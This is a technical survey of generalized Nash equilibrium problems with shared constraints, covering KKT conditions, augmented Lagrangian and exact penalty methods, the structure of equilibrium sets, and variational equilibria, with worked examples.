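Some solvers instead loosen the test by dividing the KKT error by the size of the multipliers, as *On scaled stopping criteria for a safeguarded augmented Lagrangian method* (Andreani, Haeser and colleagues, 2020) describes. The weight on the cost gradient then shrinks as the multipliers grow, so with very large multipliers the test accepts Fritz John points. With the squared capacity limit, for example, it could accept (0, 0).

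### Where the property returns

Bueno and colleagues prove that every equilibrium is an approximate KKT point if each constraint of player i has the form

a(x_i)·b(x_-i) + c(x_-i) ≤ 0.

When the other players move, the constraint's gradient in x_i changes only by a scalar factor, and dividing the multiplier by that factor cancels the change. Ordinary Nash problems have this form, with b = 1 and c = 0. Linear constraints, the crossing rule x1·x2 ≤ 0.15 and the disc x1² + x2² ≤ 1 also have it. The counterexample does not, because its constraint contains both x1·x2 and x1²/2.

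*First-Order Algorithms for Nonlinear Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Jordan, Lin and Zampetakis, 2023) also gives convergence rates for linear shared constraints. If the game is monotone, meaning that (F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) ≥ 0 for all x and y, the paper's penalty methods reach accuracy ε in about 1/ε gradient evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the product is at least a fixed positive multiple of |x − y|², about 1/√ε evaluations are enough.

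In any jointly convex game, every variational equilibrium x̄ is an approximate KKT point, because x̄ minimises the linear function F(x̄)·y over y in C, and the approximate multipliers of this ordinary optimisation problem work for all the players at once. Multiplying each player's objective function by its own positive weight leaves the equilibria unchanged but generally changes which of them are variational. Every equilibrium that becomes variational for some choice of weights is therefore an approximate KKT point of the original game.

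### The augmented Lagrangian method

Kanzow and Steck (2016), in *Augmented Lagrangian Methods for the Solution of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, replace the game with a series of easier ones. They move the difficult constraints g into the costs and may keep simple ones, such as bounds on a player's own choice. Player i then minimises

J_i(x) + (ρ_i/2) Σ_j max(0, g_j(x) + u_ij/ρ_i)²,

where u_i is a current estimate of the player's multipliers and ρ_i is a penalty weight. Each round has five steps.

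1. Stop if the current point satisfies the KKT conditions of the original game to within the tolerance.
2. Find an approximate KKT point x of the penalised game.
3. Set λ_i = max(0, u_i + ρ_i·g(x)) for every player.
4. Keep ρ_i if the size of min(λ_i, −g(x)) has fallen by a set factor since the last round, and otherwise increase it.
5. Set u_i to λ_i, capped at a fixed maximum, and start again.

The gradient of the penalised cost is ∇_i J_i + ∇_i g ᵀ λ_i, with the same λ_i as in step 3. Step 2 therefore enforces the gradient condition, and the remaining error comes from the constraints.

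Take the game with costs (x1 − 1)² and (x2 − 1/2)² and the limit x1 + x2 ≤ 1, with ρ fixed at 1. If both multiplier estimates start at 0, the first round gives (0.875, 0.375) with multipliers of 0.25, and the second gives (0.8125, 0.3125) with multipliers of 0.375. The excess over the limit halves every round, and the choices converge to (3/4, 1/4). If the estimates start at 0.6 and 0 instead, each round adds the same amount to both, so their difference stays at 0.6 and the choices converge to (0.6, 0.4). The equilibrium reached therefore depends on the starting estimates.

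In the unbounded game where the players must choose matching numbers, the method never completes step 2. The gradients of the penalised costs are KKT errors with non-negative multipliers, so one of them is at least 1 everywhere. If both numbers must lie between 0 and 1, every penalised game has (0, 0) as its only equilibrium, and the method goes there from any starting point.

### What the convergence theorems assume

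A limit point of the method may violate the original constraints. Kanzow and Steck show that the limit point satisfies approximate KKT conditions for another game, in which each player minimises only the violation of their own penalised constraints. In the river example, the method ends at (0, 2), where the downstream country still breaches its limit.

Two results rule this out. The first assumes an extended MFCQ at the limit point, which gives each player a direction that reduces all their binding and violated constraints. The other assumes that the penalised constraints are shared and convex, that each remaining constraint is convex and restricts only one player, and that some joint choice is feasible. All players then minimise the same convex measure of violation, so the violation is zero at any KKT point of the second game.

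A feasible limit point is an approximate KKT point, but guaranteeing that it is an exact one requires a constraint qualification. Kanzow and Steck assume the joint version of CPLD. Bueno and colleagues weaken this to the joint version of cone continuity, and show that no weaker condition on the constraints guarantees an exact KKT point for all cost functions.

Their theorem for the joint version of quasinormality neither implies this result nor follows from it. It assumes that the multipliers of the constraints kept in step 2 stay bounded, and concludes that those of the penalised constraints do too. By step 3, a multiplier can grow without bound only if its constraint is violated, because u_i is capped. If the multipliers grew without bound, dividing them by their size would give non-negative weights, not all zero, that make the constraint gradients cancel, while the method's points violate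 every constraint with positive weight. Quasinormality rules out this combination.

CPLD does not guarantee that the multipliers stay bounded. In the example where player 1 faces x1 ≤ 0 and x2 − x1 ≤ 0, suppose that, with inexact solutions, x2 tends to zero as slowly as 1/k while ρ grows tenfold each round. Then x1 settles near x2/2 and violates both constraints almost equally. Both multipliers grow without bound, although their difference stays bounded.

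Kanzow and Steck also give a variant for jointly convex games in which all players share the same estimates and penalty weights. It finds variational equilibria and requires only that C satisfy ordinary CPLD, which follows from Slater's condition. In their experiments, the general method solved all but one of the test problems, typically with errors of about 10⁻¹⁰. A run counted as a success if it found any equilibrium, so these results do not show how many equilibria the method cannot find.

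*A Fast Convergent Algorithm for Solving Non-convex Partially-Decoupled Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2026) also doesn't show that its method can reach every equilibrium. The method uses an augmented Lagrangian for non-convex games, and the paper relies on standard convergence results from optimisation, which only describe where the method ends up.

### Exact penalties and error bounds

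An exact penalty method penalises the violation itself instead of its square. Player i minimises J_i(x) + ρ·r_i(x), where r_i is zero if x_i is feasible given x_-i and positive otherwise. If ρ is large enough, the penalised game can have exactly the same equilibria as the original, without estimating multipliers or increasing ρ without bound. *Exact Penalization of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Ba and Pang, 2018) illustrates this with the game above, using the penalty ρ·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1). For every ρ ≥ 1, the equilibria are the whole segment from (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 0). With ρ = 0.8, only the part with x1 between 0.6 and 0.9 remains, because ρ must be at least as large as both players' multipliers at an equilibrium.

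Their general result assumes that every player has a feasible response to every combination of the others' choices, that costs change at a rate of at most K in a player's own choice, and that an error bound holds:

r_i(x) ≥ γ·(distance from x_i to C_i(x_-i)), for some γ > 0.

If ρ > K/γ, the two games have the same equilibria. A player at distance d from their feasible set can move to its nearest point, which raises their cost by at most K·d and cuts the penalty by at least ργ·d.

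The error bound fails in the disc game with r = max(0, x1² + x2² − 1), because at x1 = 1 player 2 can move a distance d outside the feasible set with a violation of only d². In the penalised game, player 2 then chooses x2 = 1/(1 + ρ) instead of 0, so (1, 0) is not an equilibrium for any ρ. With ρ = 9, the points on the arc that remain equilibria are those with x1 ≥ 0.2 and x2 ≥ 0.1.

If r_i is instead the distance itself, γ is 1 by definition. In the disc game, with both choices between −1 and 1, the costs change at a rate of at most 6, so any ρ > 6 gives the whole arc, including the two ends, which have no multipliers. In the matching game the distance is |x1 − x2|, and ρ > 1 gives every equilibrium. But computing a distance means solving a small optimisation problem, and the penalised costs have kinks. Kanzow and Steck cite the kinks as a reason to prefer the augmented Lagrangian.

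They also prove that the playerwise MFCQ gives an error bound near a feasible point, whereas CPLD does not. For example, suppose player 1 faces x2 − min(0, x1)² ≤ 0 and is at x1 = 1 with x2 = 0, where every choice of x1 is feasible. If x2 rises to 0.01, the violation is only 0.01, but the nearest feasible choice is x1 = −0.1, a distance of 1.1 away.

The assumption that every player always has a feasible response matters too. Ba and Pang consider two players who each choose a number between 0 and 4 and prefer larger numbers, with the shared constraints x1 + x2 ≤ 2, 2x1 − x2 ≤ 2 and 2x2 − x1 ≤ 2. If the penalty is ρ > 1 times the sum of the violations, (2, 2) is an equilibrium of the penalised game, although it violates the first constraint by 2. A player who lowers their number reduces that violation but violates another constraint by the same amount. Replacing the sum with the square root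 of the sum of squared violations removes this false equilibrium, because a small new violation then adds almost nothing to the penalty.

For penalties of this second kind, they prove that the penalised game has no false equilibria for large ρ if the shared constraints are convex and satisfy Slater's condition and the players' own choice sets are compact. Unlike the error-bound result, this theorem does not guarantee that the penalised game keeps every genuine equilibrium, and in the disc game it omits some.

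### Which equilibria remain

| Shared constraint | Equilibria | Approximate KKT points among them | Left by a fixed large penalty on g | Left by a fixed large penalty on distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | segment from (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 0) | all | all | all |
| x1² + x2² ≤ 1 | quarter circle | all | all except a stretch near each end | all |
| (x1 − x2)²/2 ≤ 0, with 0 ≤ x1, x2 ≤ 1 | every (t, t) | only (0, 0) | only (0, 0) | all |

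A method can therefore converge reliably and still leave most equilibria out of any later comparison. In the matching game, the augmented Lagrangian method always returns (0, 0), so someone who ran it from many starting points might conclude that the game has only one equilibrium.

Newton-type methods may behave differently. Bueno and colleagues point out that in ordinary optimisation Newton's method can approach a solution while the KKT error stays large. This is normally a defect, because the solver does not detect the solution. In a game, it could let a method reach equilibria that the other methods cannot, but only if its stopping rule does not depend on the KKT error.

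## Why are there usually infinitely many equilibria?

Each player has their own multiplier for a shared constraint, but the constraint adds only one equation, so the equilibrium conditions have more unknowns than equations. Different values of the undetermined multipliers usually give different equilibria.

### Counting unknowns and equations

Suppose that m shared constraints bind at an equilibrium and that no player has a binding constraint of their own. The players choose n numbers in total and have N·m multipliers, so there are n + N·m unknowns. The gradient conditions supply n equations, one for each number chosen, and the binding constraints supply m more. The difference is

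(n + N·m) − (n + m) = (N − 1)·m.

When shared constraints bind, the equilibrium conditions have more unknowns than equations, so the choices and multipliers together typically form a family whose dimension is the difference. If the players had individual constraints instead, each multiplier would have its own equation, the numbers of unknowns and equations would be equal, and a typical equilibrium would be isolated.

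In the game with costs (x1 − 1)² and (x2 − 1/2)² and the limit x1 + x2 ≤ 1, the four unknowns x1, x2, λ_1 and λ_2 satisfy three equations. The solutions are the points (α, 1 − α) with multipliers λ_1 = 2(1 − α) and λ_2 = 2α − 1, and the equations alone allow any α. Because multipliers cannot be negative, α must lie between 1/2 and 1. The two multipliers always sum to 1, so moving along this segment lowers one player's shadow price and raises the other's by the same amount.

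If the same two players face this problem twice, with one limit for the morning and another for the evening, then m = 2. They can split the morning's unit at any α between 1/2 and 1 and the evening's at any β in the same range, so the equilibria form a square.

The choices alone form a smaller family if one joint choice goes with many sets of multipliers. This happens when a player's binding constraints have linearly dependent gradients in that player's own variables. Let k_i be the number of independent gradients for player i, and n_i the number of variables that player i chooses. The multipliers can balance the cost gradient in k_i directions, so player i's conditions restrict the choices by only n_i − k_i equations. With the m constraint equations, this leaves the choices a family of dimension

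k_1 + … + k_N − m,

as long as the k_i do not change nearby. The morning-and-evening game gives 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. If every player chooses a single number, no k_i can exceed 1, and the dimension is at most N − m.

For example, the original one-period game could have a second limit, x1 + 2·x2 ≤ 5/4. The point (3/4, 1/4) is an equilibrium at which both limits bind, so the formula gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Player 1's two multipliers can be any non-negative pair with sum 1/2. Player 2's can be any non-negative pair in which the first plus twice the second is 1/2. The multipliers thus have two degrees of freedom, although the choices have none.

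Nabetani, Tseng and Fukushima (2011), in *Parametrized Variational Inequality Approaches to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems with Shared Constraints*, give an intermediate case. Player 1 chooses x1, player 2 chooses x2 and x3, and the shared constraints are x2 ≤ x1 and x1 + x3 ≤ 2. Both constraints bind at the equilibria (t, t, 2 − t) with t between 0 and 4/3. The choices form a family of dimension 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, but choices and multipliers together have dimension 2. The extra dimension comes from player 1, whose multipliers can be s and 3 − 2t + s for any s ≥ 0. The two constraints bound x1 from opposite sides, so adding the same amount to both multipliers cancels out.

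### The two equal rows

Facchinei and Kanzow report that, even in well-behaved games, an equilibrium at which a constraint binds for two players has other equilibria arbitrarily close to it. The result applies when the game is jointly convex, the gradients of the binding constraints are linearly independent, and strict complementarity holds.

The KKT conditions can be written as equations, again using min(λ_i, −g(x)) = 0 for a multiplier and its constraint. Under strict complementarity the multiplier is positive and the slack −g(x) is zero, so the minimum equals the slack near the equilibrium. In the two-player example, the equations and their derivatives are as follows.

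| Equation | x1 | x2 | λ_1 | λ_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(x1 − 1) + λ_1 = 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2(x2 − 1/2) + λ_2 = 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| min(λ_1, 1 − x1 − x2) = 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| min(λ_2, 1 − x1 − x2) = 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows of the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives) are equal, so the Jacobian is singular. It maps the direction (1, −1, −2, 2) to zero. The segment of equilibria runs in this direction, so as x1 rises by 1, x2 falls by 1, λ_1 falls by 2 and λ_2 rises by 2.

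A singular Jacobian does not by itself prove that there are other solutions near a given one, since z² = 0 has derivative zero at its only root. The proof has to drop one of the equal rows and apply the implicit function theorem to the rest. This gives a curve of solutions if the remaining rows are linearly independent. Facchinei and Kanzow do not list this condition, and the result can fail without it.

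To see this, let player 1 also choose a number u and player 2 a number v. Player 1's cost becomes (x1 − 1)² + (u − v)², and player 2's becomes

(x2 − 1/2)² + (v − u − u² − (x1 − 3/4)²)².

Player 1 sets u = v, and player 2 sets v = u + u² + (x1 − 3/4)². Both equations hold only if u = 0 and x1 = 3/4. The game therefore has exactly one equilibrium, even though the limit binds there and both multipliers are 1/2.

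Such exceptions disappear under small changes to the problem. Lowering player 2's target for v by 0.01 makes the equilibria a closed loop, u² + (x1 − 3/4)² = 0.01, and raising it by 0.01 leaves no equilibria.

### The shape of the set

Dorsch, Jongen and Shikhman (*On Structure and Computation of Generalized Nash Equilibria*, 2013) showed that the count (N − 1)·m is correct for generic problems. They worked with Fritz John points, so their result also covers equilibria without KKT multipliers. Shikhman describes the equilibrium set as having higher-dimensional parts, kinks and boundary points.

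The equilibrium set can have higher-dimensional parts. If three cars share one unit of charge, each wants the whole unit, and none can draw less than zero, then every split of the unit is an equilibrium, and the splits form a triangle. With N cars, they form a set of dimension N − 1.

The equilibrium set has kinks where the set of binding constraints changes. With the limits x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 + 2·x2 ≤ 5/4, the equilibria lie on the first limit from (1, 0) to (3/4, 1/4), and on the second from there to (1/4, 1/2).

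The set of equilibria often ends where a player's multiplier falls to zero, because beyond that point the player would choose to cut back. In the charging game of Hall and colleagues, with two identical cars and one unit of charge, the equilibria run from (0.182, 0.818) to (0.818, 0.182), since neither car would gain from taking more than 0.818 at the price it would pay. The set can also end at a player's own limit, or where a multiplier grows without bound, as at the ends of the arc in the disc game.

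Pieces of different dimension can occur in one game. Nabetani and colleagues use an example of Harker's in which both players choose numbers between 0 and 10, subject to x1 + x2 ≤ 15. The costs are

J_1 = x1² + (8/3)x1·x2 − 34x1 and J_2 = x2² + (5/4)x1·x2 − 24.25x2.

One equilibrium is (5, 9). The shared limit is slack there, so m = 0 and the point is isolated. The others are the points (t, 15 − t) with t from 9 to 10. The range starts at t = 9, where player 1's multiplier is zero, and ends at t = 10, where player 1 reaches their own limit.

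### Tracing the set with weights

One way to find many equilibria is to solve a family of simpler problems, each of which gives one or a few. Positive weights r_i on the players' costs provide such a family, because they change which equilibria are variational. The weighted problem is to find x in C with

Σ_i r_i ∇_i J_i(x)·(y_i − x_i) ≥ 0 for every y in C.

Under a constraint qualification, the solutions of the variational inequality in which player i's gradient is multiplied by r_i are the equilibria whose multipliers satisfy r_1λ_1 = … = r_Nλ_N. These are the normalised equilibria with weights r.

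In the two-player example this condition is 2r_1(1 − α) = r_2(2α − 1), and solving it for α gives

α = (2r_1 + r_2) / (2(r_1 + r_2)).

Equal weights give α = 3/4. α rises towards 1 as r_1/r_2 grows and falls towards 1/2 as the ratio shrinks. No positive weights give either end point, because exactly one multiplier is zero there. Reaching α = 0.99 takes a weight ratio of 49, and reaching 0.999 takes 499.

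Allowing a weight of zero does not fix the problem. With r_2 = 0, player 2's objective drops out of the inequality, and every point (1, x2) with x2 ≤ 0 is a solution, but only (1, 0) is an equilibrium.

With a single shared constraint, the only equilibria that no choice of weights can produce are ones at which some player's multiplier is zero or does not exist. If every multiplier is positive, the weights r_i = 1/λ_i satisfy the condition, as Nabetani and colleagues point out. Only the ratios of the weights matter, so there are N − 1 free parameters, which is also the dimension of the equilibrium set.

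In the two-player example the missed equilibria are limits of ones that weights do produce. Hall and colleagues warn that this is not always so, and the three-variable game of Nabetani and colleagues is an example. The path (t, t, 2 − t) reaches (4/3, 4/3, 2/3) at t = 4/3, then turns and continues in a straight line to (2, 1, 0). Nabetani and colleagues list only two points of this second segment, but every point on it is an equilibrium. On the first segment the two players' multipliers are never proportional. On the second, player 2's multipliers are zero and player 1's are not, except at (2, 1, 0), where all are zero. Weights therefore produce only the end point (2, 1, 0) of the entire path.

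With several binding constraints, most equilibria usually do not correspond to any choice of weights, even when all the multipliers are positive. Fixing the weights forces the ratios between the players' multipliers to be the same on every constraint, which, as Shikhman notes, adds (N − 1)·m equations. These equations remove all the freedom, so for a generic problem the normalised equilibria with given weights are isolated. Varying the weights restores only N − 1 of the (N − 1)·m dimensions. In the morning-and-evening game, the same formula determines both α and β, so weights produce only the diagonal α = β of the square, without its two ends.

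One choice of weights can also have several solutions. In Harker's example, the weights 3 and 1 give the solutions (5, 9), (9.8, 5.2) and (10, 5). The unweighted problem has a strongly monotone pseudo-gradient and only one solution, but unequal weights can destroy monotonicity. Shikhman gives an example with three normalised equilibria for every ratio r_1/r_2 strictly between 1/2 and 3/2, and small changes to the game do not remove them.

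### Personal prices and quotas

Nabetani and colleagues propose two other families of variational inequalities that avoid these gaps. The first adds a term ω_i·g(x), with ω_i ≥ 0, to each player i's cost. The variational inequality has one common multiplier π, so player i's total multiplier is π + ω_i. Every equilibrium with multipliers λ_i solves this problem for some choice of the ω_i, and they can be chosen so that, for each constraint, at least one player's ω_i component is zero. A solution is an equilibrium of the original game if every player's ω_i is zero for the constraints that do not bind.

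In the two-player example, a charge ω_2 from 0 to 1 on player 2 alone gives α = (3 + ω_2)/4. A charge ω_1 in the same range on player 1 alone gives α = (3 − ω_1)/4. Together these charges cover the whole segment, including both ends. If ω_2 is 2, player 2 chooses −1/2, the limit is slack, and the result is not an equilibrium of the original game.

Charges also leave a monotone game monotone when each constraint function is a sum of convex functions that each depend on one player's choice. However, the right charges can be hard to find. In Harker's example, the charges on player 2 that give the points between (9, 6) and (10, 5) lie between 1 and 1.083. A grid with steps of 0.1 finds the two ends of this segment but no points between them.

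The second family divides the limit in each shared constraint among the players as quotas, which requires the constraint to be a sum of separate terms, one for each player. The players then face an ordinary game with fixed choice sets. A solution is an equilibrium of the original game if, for each shared constraint, either all players exhaust their quotas or none does. In the two-player example, quotas of 0.7 and 0.3 give the equilibrium (0.7, 0.3). With quotas of 0.3 and 0.7, player 2 uses only 0.5, and (0.3, 0.5) is not an equilibrium because player 1 would gain by using some of what player 2 leaves unused.

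Quotas do not depend on multipliers, so they also give equilibria that have no multipliers. In the disc game, the quotas x1² ≤ 1 and x2² ≤ 0 lead to (1, 0), which no finite charge can produce.

*On describing the solution sets of generalized Nash games with shared constraints* (Cojocaru, Wild and Small, 2018) extended these families and developed a computational method for describing entire solution sets. *A parametrized variational inequality approach to track the solution set* (Migot and Cojocaru, 2020) extended the approach to games whose constraints are not shared, by approximating those constraints with an "umbrella" shared constraint.

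Mastroeni, Pappalardo and Raciti (2020), in *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems and Variational Inequalities in Lebesgue Spaces*, studied players who choose functions instead of finite lists of numbers. They also let the weights be functions, whereas earlier work kept them constant, but the method still finds only some of the equilibria. In the morning-and-evening game, using separate weights for the two periods lets α and β differ, and every point inside the square becomes a normalised equilibrium for some weights.

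### Computing the whole set

The most complete results are for linear-quadratic games, in which the costs are quadratic and the constraints linear. For a given set of binding constraints, the KKT conditions are linear equations and inequalities, so the equilibria form a finite union of polyhedra. For small games, a computer can list the corners of each polyhedron. *NashOpt* gives a mixed-integer programming formulation that computes all the equilibria of such a game, in which binary variables can encode which constraints bind.

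Hall and colleagues combine the players' best responses instead. Each best response is affine on each of finitely many regions. For each combination of one region per player, their procedure solves the resulting linear system and keeps the solutions that lie in the chosen regions. A singular system can give a family of equilibria. In the charging game this happens whenever the capacity binds, and the family has N − 1 dimensions because charge can move between cars without changing the total. The procedure covers all values of parameters such as the available capacity at once. But the number of regions per player can reach 2 to the power of the number of constraints, and the combinations multiply across players.

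*Characterizing and Computing the Set of Nash Equilibria via Vector Optimization* (2021) describes the equilibria without multipliers, as exactly the points that are Pareto optimal in N optimisation problems at once, one for each player. Player i's problem compares two joint choices only if all the other players choose the same in both, and ranks the one with the lower cost J_i as better. A feasible point is Pareto optimal in this problem if no other feasible point beats it, which means player i is already making a best response. The result also holds for individual constraints, and the method can find infinite sets of equilibria.

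For other games, researchers usually sample charges or quotas, and the number of samples grows quickly. With N players, m shared constraints and s values for each positive charge, the grid of Nabetani and colleagues has (N·s^(N−1) + 1)^m points. One of their test problems is an electricity market with two firms and six shared constraints. With ten values per charge, they would have to solve 21⁶, or about 86 million, variational inequalities. They therefore allow charges on at most two constraints at a time and stop searching a part of the grid if 200 samples there produce no equilibrium. Hall and colleagues wrote in 2026 that with several shared constraints the set of equilibria has no closed-form expression and is still difficult to approximate numerically.

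## What sets the variational equilibrium apart?

Finding every equilibrium of a game takes so much work that most methods look for only one, usually the variational equilibrium. *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2026) restricts itself to variational equilibria because generalised Nash equilibria are hard to characterise and compute in general. Other reasons to choose the variational equilibrium are that it gives every player the same shadow price, is often unique, and withstands more deviations than other equilibria do. Its weaknesses are that it depends on the units in which the players measure their costs and that some games have equilibria but no variational one.

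### Equal multipliers

Let x solve the variational inequality, so that F(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0 for every y in C. Pick a player i and any choice z_i that is feasible against x_-i. Because the constraint is shared, the joint choice y = (z_i, x_-i) lies in C. It differs from x only in player i's part, so the inequality reduces to

∇_i J_i(x)·(z_i − x_i) ≥ 0.

Since J_i is convex in x_i, it follows that

J_i(z_i, x_-i) ≥ J_i(x) + ∇_i J_i(x)·(z_i − x_i) ≥ J_i(x).

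No player i gains by switching to z_i, so x is a GNE. *On generalized Nash games and variational inequalities* (Facchinei, Fischer and Piccialli, 2007) uses this reduction to compute equilibria and analyses which ones it finds.

It finds the equilibria with equal multipliers. A point x solves the variational inequality exactly when it minimises the linear function F(x)·y over all y in C. If the constraint functions are convex and C satisfies Slater's condition, this ordinary optimisation problem has multipliers λ ≥ 0 with λ·g(x) = 0 and

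F(x) + ∇g(x)ᵀ λ = 0.

Player i's part of this equation is ∇_i J_i(x) + ∇_i g(x)ᵀ λ = 0, which is that player's own KKT condition. The same λ appears in every player's condition.

Conversely, suppose that x is feasible and satisfies all the players' KKT conditions with one common λ. For any y in C, convexity gives ∇g_j(x)·(y − x) ≤ g_j(y) − g_j(x) for each constraint j, and therefore

F(x)·(y − x) = −Σ_j λ_j ∇g_j(x)·(y − x) ≥ −Σ_j λ_j (g_j(y) − g_j(x)) = −λ·g(y) ≥ 0.

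So x solves the variational inequality, and this direction needs no constraint qualification. If a player has several possible multipliers, the players need only have one set in common for the shared constraints. Multipliers for constraints that apply to only one player, such as a lower bound on that player's own choice, need not match anyone else's.

In the game with costs (x1 − 1)² and (x2 − 1/2)² and the shared constraint x1 + x2 ≤ 1, the multipliers at the equilibrium (α, 1 − α) are 2(1 − α) and 2α − 1. They are equal only at α = 3/4, so (3/4, 1/4) is the only variational equilibrium.

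### Harker's theorem

In 1991 Harker proved a more general result, which applies to any quasi-variational inequality. Let K(x) be the product of the response sets C_i(x_-i), and suppose that a closed convex set A has two properties:

- every x in A lies in K(x);
- K(x) is contained in A for every x in A.

Then every solution x of the variational inequality over A also solves the quasi-variational inequality, because x lies in K(x) and the inequality holds for all y in A, including all y in K(x). Harker also required A to be compact, but Kulkarni and Shanbhag (2012), in *Revisiting Generalized Nash Games and Variational Inequalities*, point out that A only has to be closed.

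Harker's theorem does not apply to the two-player game when both choices must be non-negative, because no set A satisfies its hypotheses. A point x lies in K(x) only if it is feasible, so A must be part of C. Take any x in A. Each player can cut their own choice to zero, so K(x) contains (0, 0), and A must contain it too. A must then also contain K(0, 0), which is the whole square with corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), but (1, 1) violates the limit. Facchinei and colleagues had already suggested that the hypotheses are hard to satisfy, and Kulkarni and Shanbhag prove that they are impossible to satisfy in most games with shared constraints.

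The obstacle is that K(x) includes combinations in which several players claim the same spare capacity. Replacing K(x) with K(x) ∩ C removes them without changing the equilibria, because a GNE only has to be stable against changes by one player at a time, and K(x) ∩ C still contains all of those changes. The set A = C now has both properties, so Harker's theorem gives the reduction proved above. Kulkarni and Shanbhag show that this indirect approach, using a modified problem with the same solutions, works for every game with shared constraints.

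The reduction gives a sufficient but not necessary condition for a GNE. Calderón and Cotrina (2023), in *The generalized Nash game proposed by Rosen*, use variational inequalities to derive necessary and sufficient conditions.

### A change of units

Suppose that player 2's cost doubles to 2(x2 − 1/2)². Player 2 ranks all choices as before, so the best responses do not change, and the equilibria are still the points (α, 1 − α) with α between 1/2 and 1. But player 2's multiplier doubles to 4α − 2, and it now equals player 1's multiplier when

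2 − 2α = 4α − 2,

which gives α = 2/3. The variational equilibrium has moved from (3/4, 1/4) to (2/3, 1/3), and Facchinei and Kanzow use this calculation to explain why Rosen's definition includes weights.

Other changes that leave a player's preferences alone also move it:

| Player 2's cost | λ_2 at (α, 1 − α) | Variational equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| (x2 − 1/2)² | 2α − 1 | (3/4, 1/4) |
| 2(x2 − 1/2)² | 4α − 2 | (2/3, 1/3) |
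| (x2 − 1/2)⁴ | 4(α − 1/2)³ | about (0.89, 0.11) |

With the fourth power, player 2 still wants to be as close to 1/2 as possible, but small shortfalls now add very little to its cost, so it gets a smaller share at the variational equilibrium. Identifying a GNE requires only knowing what each player prefers. Identifying the variational equilibrium also requires comparing the players' marginal costs, which makes sense if all the costs are in euros, for example, but not if each player has a private scale of discomfort.

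### Rosen's uniqueness theorem

Rosen avoided the choice of units by making the weights part of the definition. Under Slater's condition, the normalised equilibria with weights r are the variational equilibria of the game in which each player i has the cost r_i J_i. Let F_r(x) = (r_1∇_1 J_1(x), …, r_N∇_N J_N(x)) be the pseudo-gradient of that game.

Rosen worked with payoffs, which are the negatives of costs. The weighted sum of payoffs is diagonally strictly concave if, written in terms of costs,

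(F_r(x) − F_r(y))·(x − y) > 0 for all distinct x and y in C.

With equal weights, diagonal strict concavity means that F is strictly monotone, which is slightly more than a monotone game requires. Rosen's theorem assumes that C is compact and convex and satisfies Slater's condition, and that each player's cost is convex in their own choice. If diagonal strict concavity also holds for the weights r, there is exactly one normalised equilibrium with those weights.

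Rosen's existence proof uses Kakutani's theorem to show that there is at least one such equilibrium. To prove uniqueness, suppose x and y both solve the variational inequality for F_r. Then F_r(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0 and F_r(y)·(x − y) ≥ 0. Adding these gives (F_r(x) − F_r(y))·(x − y) ≤ 0, which contradicts diagonal strict concavity unless x = y.

In the two-player game, F_r(x) = (2r_1(x1 − 1), 2r_2(x2 − 1/2)), so

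(F_r(x) − F_r(y))·(x − y) = 2r_1(x1 − y1)² + 2r_2(x2 − y2)².

This is positive whenever x and y differ, so each choice of weights gives only one normalised equilibrium. The theorem doesn't imply that the GNE is unique, and this game has a segment of them. If the players have only constraints of their own, however, the weights don't affect the solutions, because each player's part of the inequality can be checked separately. Such a game therefore has only one Nash equilibrium if diagonal strict concavity holds for at least one choice of weights.

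### Why diagonal strict concavity is a strong demand

The two-player game passes the test easily because neither cost depends on the other player's choice. In general, diagonal strict concavity limits how strongly the players' costs may interact. Suppose two players each choose one number and have quadratic costs. Let a_i be the rate at which player i's marginal cost rises with their own choice, and b_i the rate at which it rises with the other player's choice. When the feasible region has an interior, the condition is

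4·r_1·r_2·a_1·a_2 > (r_1b_1 + r_2b_2)², with a_1 and a_2 positive.

Convexity in each player's own choice, which is all that the existence theorem asks of the costs, says nothing about b_1 and b_2.

In Harker's example, with costs x1² + (8/3)x1·x2 − 34x1 and x2² + (5/4)x1·x2 − 24.25x2, both a_1 and a_2 are 2, while b_1 = 8/3 and b_2 = 5/4. With equal weights the left side is 16 and the right side about 15.3, so the condition barely holds. It holds only if r_1/r_2 lies between about 0.20 and 1.12. The weights r_1 = 3 and r_2 = 1, which give three normalised equilibria, fall outside this range. Nabetani and colleagues show that, for linear pseudo-gradients, a large enough weight on player 1 destroys monotonicity whenever player 1's marginal cost depends on player 2's choice.

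The condition can become harder to satisfy as the number of players grows. Suppose N players have equal weights and each has the cost x_i²/2 + c·x_i·(sum of the others' choices). If c is positive, each player's use raises the others' marginal costs, as in a congested network, and the condition is c < 1. If c is negative, each player's use lowers the others' marginal costs and so encourages them to use more, and the condition is c > −1/(N − 1). With eleven players, c must be above −0.1, so even mild encouragement breaks the condition.

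Interactions of opposite sign can cancel. If b_1 = −b_2 and the weights are equal, the right side is zero, so the interaction can be arbitrarily strong. This happens in games where one player chases another and both care equally about the distance.

### Local uniqueness without convexity

Shikhman asks a more modest question that does not need convex costs or a convex region: does a normalised equilibrium have others arbitrarily close to it? Shikhman studies normalised KKT points, which are the feasible points that satisfy the KKT conditions of the weighted game with one common set of multipliers for the shared constraints. In a non-convex problem some of them may not be equilibria. Such a point is nondegenerate if

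- the full gradients of the binding constraints are linearly independent (the whole-game LICQ);
- every binding constraint has a strictly positive multiplier;
- the matrix of derivatives of the weighted gradient conditions is nonsingular on the directions tangent to the binding constraints.

Every nondegenerate point is isolated. If other normalised KKT points with the same weights came arbitrarily close, the whole-game LICQ would force their multipliers to converge to those of the original point. The multipliers of the constraints binding there would then be positive near the limit, so the same constraints would bind. All these points would solve the same square system of equations with a nonsingular Jacobian, which by the inverse function theorem has only one solution nearby. Shikhman also proves that for fixed weights all the normalised KKT points of a generic problem are nondegenerate.

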